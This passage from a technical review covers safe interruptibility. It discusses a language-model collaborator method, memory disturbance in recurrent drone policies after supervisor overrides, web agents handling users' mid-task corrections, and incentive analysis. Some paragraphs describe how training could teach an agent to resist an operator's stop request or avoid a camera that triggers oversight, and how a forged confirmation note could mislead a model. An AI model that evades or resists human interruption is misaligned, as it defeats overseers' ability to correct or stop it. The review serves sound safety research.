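There seems to be no published test of the replay proposal, and the closest later experiments have other aims. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of keeping five deep learning algorithms safe while they balanced a pendulum and stabilised a small drone. Replacing unsafe actions worked best on average, and penalising the agent whenever the safety check stepped in improved training further. Such a penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid overrides, which is sensible if a fixed check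 blocks only actions the agent should unlearn anyway, but is the opposite of interruption-blindness. Conrad and colleagues come closer to pruning, since they exclude the steps on which a supervisor flies a drone from the updates to the drone's policy.

### A conversation as a modified-action process

*Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2025) applies the modified-action process to language models. One model, the *collaborator*, works on a puzzle as part of a group. Another, the *intervener*, has a fixed policy and makes a suggestion aᴵ at every turn. The state s is the conversation so far, and the collaborator draws its reply from π_C(· | s, aᴵ).

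In one of their puzzles, a group has to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. If the cards show U, S, 8 and 9, the group should turn over U and 9. Suppose the intervener suggests turning over 8 as well. A good collaborator should decline, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind an even number.

Nath and Krishnaswamy argue that standard training produces collaborators that cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones. They rely on Langlois and Everitt's finding that a policy that is optimal when its actions are not changed is generally not optimal when they are. Langlois and Everitt considered the lower reward acceptable in exchange for an agent that does not work around its supervisor, whereas Nath and Krishnaswamy treat it as a problem to fix.

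Their theorem to this effect is doubtful. If the intervener's policy is fixed and its suggestions are part of what the collaborator sees, the conversation is an ordinary decision process, and an optimal policy already accounts for the intervener's habits. In the proof, they say that standard training treats suggestions as "static state information", but they don't show why this would reduce reward. Real training is far from optimal, so their method could still help.

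### The counterfactual penalty

Their method, the Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), trains the collaborator to maximise

E[Σ γᵗ·U] − λ_H·KL(π_C(· | s, aᴵ) ‖ π_ref(· | s, aᴵ)) − λ_Intent·KL(π_C(· | s, aᴵ) ‖ π_C(· | s_CF, aᴵ)).

U is the reward for progress on the task. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term keeps the collaborator close to a reference model π_ref and is standard in language-model training. The third term, which is new, penalizes the collaborator if its replies would have been much less likely in the counterfactual state s_CF. This state is the same conversation with an added warning that the intervener's suggestion will "definitely not improve your performance".

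Suppose the collaborator agrees to turn over 8 60% of the time without the warning, but only 20% of the time with it. Counting only two options, agreeing and not agreeing, the divergence is 0.6·ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. If it agreed only 30% of the time without the warning, the divergence would be about 0.03. The penalty would be just as large for a good suggestion, such as turning over 9, so only the task reward can teach the collaborator which suggestions to accept.

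Computing the penalty takes only one extra pass through the network. The collaborator writes its reply to the ordinary prompt, and the extra pass gives the probability of the same words after the warning.

### What the experiments found

Nath and Krishnaswamy first had GPT-4o play both roles to produce example conversations. They then trained copies of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, to imitate the collaborator's side. They trained these copies further with ICR or one of several standard methods, including PPO, a policy-gradient method, and DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. ICR also uses PPO to optimise its objective. In the test, every collaborator faced the same GPT-4o intervener in 100 conversations of 15 turns on each puzzle.

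In the second puzzle, the group works out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale. The score is the share of correct statements multiplied by the number of statements the group agrees on, out of 37 possible. The score for the card puzzle is the accuracy of the final choice. In a second version of each puzzle, the collaborators state their positions in a fixed format instead of talking.

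| Training | Blocks, talking | Blocks, fixed format | Cards, talking | Cards, fixed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.97 | 6.04 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 7.37 | 7.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| DPO | 9.56 | 7.60 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| ICR | 14.06 | 10.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

ICR's lead is large for the blocks and modest for the cards. When the collaborators talk, a language model infers their positions from what they write, which could distort the scores. ICR also leads on the fixed-format scores, which can be computed without a language model. ICR's collaborators also agreed on more, although training rewarded them only for being correct.

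Further tests with 50 conversations per puzzle help explain the gain. When Nath and Krishnaswamy hid the suggestions from ICR collaborators, the block score was only 7.23, so these agents use their partner's advice. Ordinary PPO with the warning added to half the training prompts reached 8.34, which suggests that the penalty matters, not just exposure to the warning. With an untrained Llama-3-8B as intervener, ICR collaborators scored 8.45, so most of their advantage depends on a strong partner.

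The strength of the penalty also affects training reward. In the fixed-format card puzzle, Nath and Krishnaswamy compared λ_Intent values of 0.01, 0.2 and 1.0 and got the highest reward with 0.2. They conclude that the weakest penalty left the collaborator poor at telling helpful suggestions from misleading ones, while the strongest made it prioritize consistency over solving the puzzle. They used three random seeds and measured only training reward in this comparison.

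It is less clear that the collaborators learned to judge advice. A model can also reduce the penalty by learning to disregard the warning while still following suggestions as readily as before. After training, different wordings of the warning hardly changed the probabilities of the model's replies, which fits either explanation. The published conversations also give mixed evidence. In one, the intervener rightly hinted that an odd number might have a vowel on its other side, but most of the trained collaborators kept to the wrong cards. In another, a collaborator began with the right cards, E and 5, but later agreed with the group on E, T and 2 after the intervener asked it how to check T.

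### When "interruptible" means open to advice

Nath and Krishnaswamy call their collaborators safely interruptible, citing Orseau and Armstrong, but they use the term in a different sense. In the override scheme, an operator replaces the agent's action regardless of what the agent would have preferred, and the learning rule prevents the replacement from affecting what the agent learns. In the conversation, the intervener's words reach the collaborator as input, and the collaborator decides what to do with them. Strictly, its action is not modified, because it gives the reply it chose.

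Training an agent to reject bad advice is useful in a classroom or a meeting, but it could also lead the agent to resist an operator. Suppose the intervener writes "stop working on this and hand over to me". The task reward favours carrying on, because the collaborator would earn no more of it by obeying. The penalty also favours carrying on, because it discourages any reply that the collaborator would not have given if told to expect no benefit from the suggestion. Nath and Krishnaswamy did not test such instructions, and their collaborators only solve puzzles. An agent with real powers that was trained this way would need to be stoppable without being persuaded.

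## What an override leaves in an agent's memory: drones and web agents

Interruption-blindness protects what an agent learns in training. After training, the agent's policy is fixed, so it learns nothing from an override. But if the agent chooses actions based on its history, the override stays in its memory and can make it act badly after the operator returns control.

Many such agents use a *recurrent* network. The network keeps a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, z, and updates it at every step from the latest observation o:

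z_t = F(z_{t−1}, o_t).

The policy chooses its action from z_t. During an override, the network keeps updating z, but the observations result from someone else's actions. At *handback*, when the policy regains control, it must act on a memory of manoeuvres it did not choose. Conrad and colleagues measured how much this harms a simulated drone and how much of the harm a designer can prevent.

### An aircraft that has to remember

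The aircraft flies at constant speed across a flat area of 20 by 20 metres and can only steer. Each time step lasts a tenth of a second. Ten other aircraft move around it at a third of its speed, sometimes changing direction at random. It can track at most the three nearest ones within 8 metres. Its information about them refreshes every two to six steps, and on 15% of steps it has none. It sees its destination for five steps and then not for the next 40.

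Memory is essential here. A policy without it reached the destination in only about 10% of flights with three other aircraft, while the recurrent policy did so in more than 75% of flights at every stage of training, with up to ten aircraft.

Conrad and colleagues used five kinds of scripted supervisor:

- a simple avoidance rule that sees only what the policy sees;
- a planner that knows every aircraft's true position and steers towards the goal;
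- a cautious supervisor that turns away from the nearest aircraft and ignores the goal;
- an attacker that steers away from the goal and towards traffic, stopping short of an immediate crash;
- straight flight, as after a lost radio link, which the policy never met in training.

They simulated each flight twice, with the same starting conditions and the same random seed for the traffic. The policy flew throughout in one version, and in the other a supervisor took over at step 100 or 140, for 10 or 20 steps. A flight counts as a *lost success* if it fails with the override but succeeds without it. They excluded pairs with a crash during the override or within 15 steps of handback, to avoid counting a supervisor's mistakes. This also excludes any crash that a disturbed memory causes in the first second and a half after handback.

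### Reading the hidden state

To find out what the memory contains, Conrad and colleagues fitted *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity, such as the distance to the nearest aircraft, from the hidden state. A probe's score is 1 minus its mean squared error, with each quantity scaled so that always guessing the average scores about 0. In uninterrupted flights, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the aircraft's own position and 0.72 for the distance to the nearest other aircraft. Probes for the same quantities 30 steps earlier scored 0.55 to 0.64.

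After an override, the scores fell most for past events and for the policy's next action. They fell less for the current surroundings, which new observations help to reconstruct. Lost successes made up 39% of the quarter of flights with the smallest drop in scores and 54% of the quarter with the largest. The link between larger drops and lost successes remained after Conrad and colleagues accounted for the aircraft's displacement, its heading error and its distance from traffic at handback.

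A lower score doesn't prove that the information is gone, since the network may have stored it in a form the probe cannot read. Conrad and colleagues tried to correct for this but acknowledge that linear probes cannot settle the question.

Transplanting memory between flights gives more direct evidence that memory matters. Researchers took the network's memory at handback from an interrupted flight and put it into the matching uninterrupted flight, leaving the aircraft's position and current observation unchanged. This raised the collision rate by 4.6%. So a disturbed memory can cause crashes even when the aircraft is where it would have been without an override, though displacement also does harm.

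### Why the disturbance lasts

When Conrad and colleagues fed the same observations to the interrupted and uninterrupted networks after handback, the difference between their memories shrank, but it shrank much less in real flights. They propose that a feedback loop maintains the difference: the altered memory leads to a different turn, which takes the aircraft to a different place, where new observations alter the memory again.

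Long unbroken overrides did the most harm. The lost-success rate was about 30% with four overrides of five steps each, 37% with two of ten steps, and 48% with a single one of 20 steps. Three overrides of ten steps gave only 35%, although they totalled 30 steps rather than 20. Short periods of control between overrides may let the policy correct its memory. These rates are comparable only within this experiment; in another, 20-step overrides gave a rate of 30% with the attacker and 23% with straight flight.

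Erasing the memory at handback made collisions more frequent, because it also erased information about the mission that the policy needed. Freezing or blanking the observations during the override did not reliably help either.

### Telling the network who was flying

The ordinary recurrent policy observes the aircraft's last two turns but not who chose them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can matter. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one, so a model trained on the expert's choices learns that the opened box contains the prize. If the model then picks a box at random and treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts a certain win, though its real chance is one half. An agent can learn from the effects of its own action but not from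 having chosen it, whereas someone else's choice can reveal what that person knows.

The same applies to the aircraft. Suppose there is a 20% chance that another aircraft, which it can't see, is on its right. A supervisor who can see the traffic would turn left 90% of the time if the other aircraft is there and 10% of the time if it isn't. If the supervisor turns left, the probability that the other aircraft is there rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If the policy made the same turn on its own, the probability would stay at 20%. To update its memory correctly, the network has to distinguish the supervisor's turns from the policy's.

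Conrad and colleagues therefore add two inputs: the turn that the policy proposed on the previous step, and a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that turn. The flag does not indicate which supervisor intervened or why. The researchers build three networks that use these inputs in different ways.

- The *dual-feature* network processes the override inputs and the ordinary observations separately, then feeds both into one memory.
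- The *dual-memory* network keeps a separate memory for the override inputs and combines it with the main memory only when it chooses an action.
- The *gated* network uses the override inputs to adjust the ordinary observations before they reach the memory. Each feature e becomes α·e + δ, where the network computes α and δ from the override inputs.

All three trained with overrides, which rose from none of the flights to half of them. The ordinary recurrent policy trained the same way but without the extra inputs.

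In the main test, the collision rate after handback was 15% for the ordinary policy and 4% to 6% for the new networks. Mission failures caused by the override fell from 23% to between 7% and 14%. At best, the new networks reduced these collisions by 74% and these failures by 69%. When nobody intervened, they succeeded at least about as often as the ordinary policy.

The gains were more uneven when the supervisor reacted to traffic. It took over if another aircraft came within 2 metres and let go once all were at least 3 metres away. With a trigger that fired only some of the time, the rate of lost successes fell from about 47% to between 24% and 38%. With a trigger that always fired, the rate was 24% for the dual-feature network and 29% for the gated one, but the dual-memory network, at 47%, did little better than the ordinary policy. Conrad and colleagues suggest that information about an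 override may help more if it shapes the memory as the memory forms. In another test, one human operator intervened in 40 flights per network, and the rate of lost successes fell from about 65% to between 21% and 25%.

These improvements are large, but they come from a simplified two-dimensional world, and Conrad and colleagues want to repeat the training with more random seeds. Their networks also receive the flag and the earlier proposal together, so the results do not show how much each one helps.

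### Users who change their minds

Agents built on language models keep their history mostly as text, including the user's request and their own earlier steps. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a user interrupts such an agent while it works on a website. The user interrupts by sending a message, and the agent keeps control of its actions.

The researchers adapted 165 tasks on five kinds of site: a forum, a code repository, a shop, a shop's management system and a map. For each task, a language model wrote an altered request and a later message that restored the original meaning by adding a missing detail, correcting a wrong one or retracting an unnecessary one. The researchers checked that each message was needed to solve the task. They first ran the agent on the altered request alone, then replayed that run and inserted the message 60%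 of the way through.

The table, calculated from their outcome counts, gives the share of tasks each model solved after the message. The figures in brackets are for runs without the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
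| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

The models clearly used the messages, but even the best one failed on almost half of the tasks. It is hard to say how many of these failures the interruption caused, because the comparison runs never received the complete request. Some tasks may have been too difficult.

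In a typical failure, the agent kept an outdated assumption. One user asked it to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent had already requested a route from downtown Pittsburgh when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, a local attraction. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the form and computed the route again. The agent's earlier actions had changed the page as well as its memory, much as an override leaves the aircraft in a different place with a different hidden state.

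Zou and colleagues report that late messages reduce weaker models' performance more. Their evidence is unreliable, because the table comparing timings repeats three rows of figures exactly for Haiku and DeepSeek. The rows for the two strongest models, Opus and Sonnet, show no such repetition. When the message came four-fifths of the way through instead of one-fifth, the share of tasks solved rose from 47% to 57% for Opus and fell from 47% to 42% for Sonnet.

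Telling a model where a message comes from can help it, as the flag helps the aircraft. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) changed problems while models were still reasoning about them, and accuracy fell by up to 60% when the change came late. The models often doubted that the update was genuine and kept working on the old problem. A short note, written as if the model had confirmed that the update came from the user, removed the loss on two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on harder mathematics and programming. An attacker could also write such a note.

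Newer models have not reliably solved the problem. In *IHBench* (2026), Salimi, Ma and colleagues tested 27 configurations of voice models that guide customers through a procedure. A model should finish its sentence after a listener says "mm-hm". Google's Gemini 2.5 models did so 62% to 68% of the time, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so only 13% to 32% of the time. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) found that language models for clinical conversations also differ in how well they recover from patients' interruptions.

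### Can an agent be aware of interruptions and still blind to them?

The aircraft flies better when it has information about an override, and the web agent has to act on the user's message, but a blind learner must not let interruptions shape its values. An agent can meet both requirements if it uses the interruption to decide what to do now but gains no reason to influence whether it is interrupted.

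*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) names the two relationships. An agent has a *response incentive* for a fact if every optimal policy reacts to that fact. It has an *instrumental control incentive* if it can gain reward by influencing the fact. In the paper's example, the designers of a system that recommends posts want it to respond to users' interests but not to manipulate users' opinions to get more clicks. Similarly, the aircraft should respond to the flag after an override without having a reason to prevent or provoke the next override.

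An agent has a control incentive over an override only if a causal chain runs from its decision, through the override, to its reward. A designer can break the first link by making overrides independent of what the agent does, or the second by having the agent learn values for a future without overrides. Q-learning breaks the second link when the agent can observe the full state of its environment.

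In Conrad and colleagues' training, the aircraft has little influence over whether it is overridden. The program picks a random time for the override at the start of each flight, so the aircraft can avoid it only by arriving before then. The policy is still not blind to interruptions in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. Training does not directly reward or penalise what the policy proposes while a supervisor is in control, but it does credit or blame earlier actions for what happens during and after the override. With their settings, an unexpectedly good or bad result ten steps after an action counts more than half as much as an immediate one.

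The aircraft can therefore learn to prepare for overrides. Suppose a short route through traffic is worth 10 and a longer, emptier one is worth 9. An override reduces the value of the short route by 8 and the long one by 2, and half of the flights on each route have an override. The short route is worth 6 on average and the long one 8, so the aircraft learns to take the long one. A blind learner would take the short one. This preparation seems harmless and resembles what Orseau and Armstrong want from an agent that expects a scheduled pause.

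Training this way would be riskier if the overrides depended on the aircraft's behaviour. If the supervisor stepped in whenever traffic came close, the aircraft would learn to keep its distance, which is what the designers want. But if a person intervened only when a camera could see the aircraft, the same method could teach it to avoid the camera. This is the adversarial state incentive that Langlois and Everitt describe. Conrad and colleagues used traffic-triggered overrides only in tests after training, when the policy could no longer learn from them.

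Knowing which actions were overridden can even help a learner stay interruption-blind. Suppose an aircraft the drone cannot see is equally likely to be on its left or its right. Turning away from the aircraft earns 1, turning towards it earns 0, and a cautious third option always earns 0.7. Without the supervisor, the drone would average 0.5 by turning left, so it should choose the cautious option. But a supervisor who sees the traffic always turns away from the aircraft. If nine in ten of the recorded left turns were the supervisor's, left turns would appear to earn 0.95 on average, and even Q-learning would prefer them. With the flag, the learner can leave out the supervisor's turns, as in pruning, and recover the correct value of 0.5.

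A recurrent learner could therefore skip the overridden steps when it updates its values, but keep the flag in its memory and learn how to act after handback. If it looked only one step ahead in each update, the consequences of an override would not affect the value of the actions before it. This works if overrides come at random times, but not if the supervisor responds to danger that the agent cannot see, because the remaining steps then make the world look safer than it is, as they did for Bob's car on the icy road.
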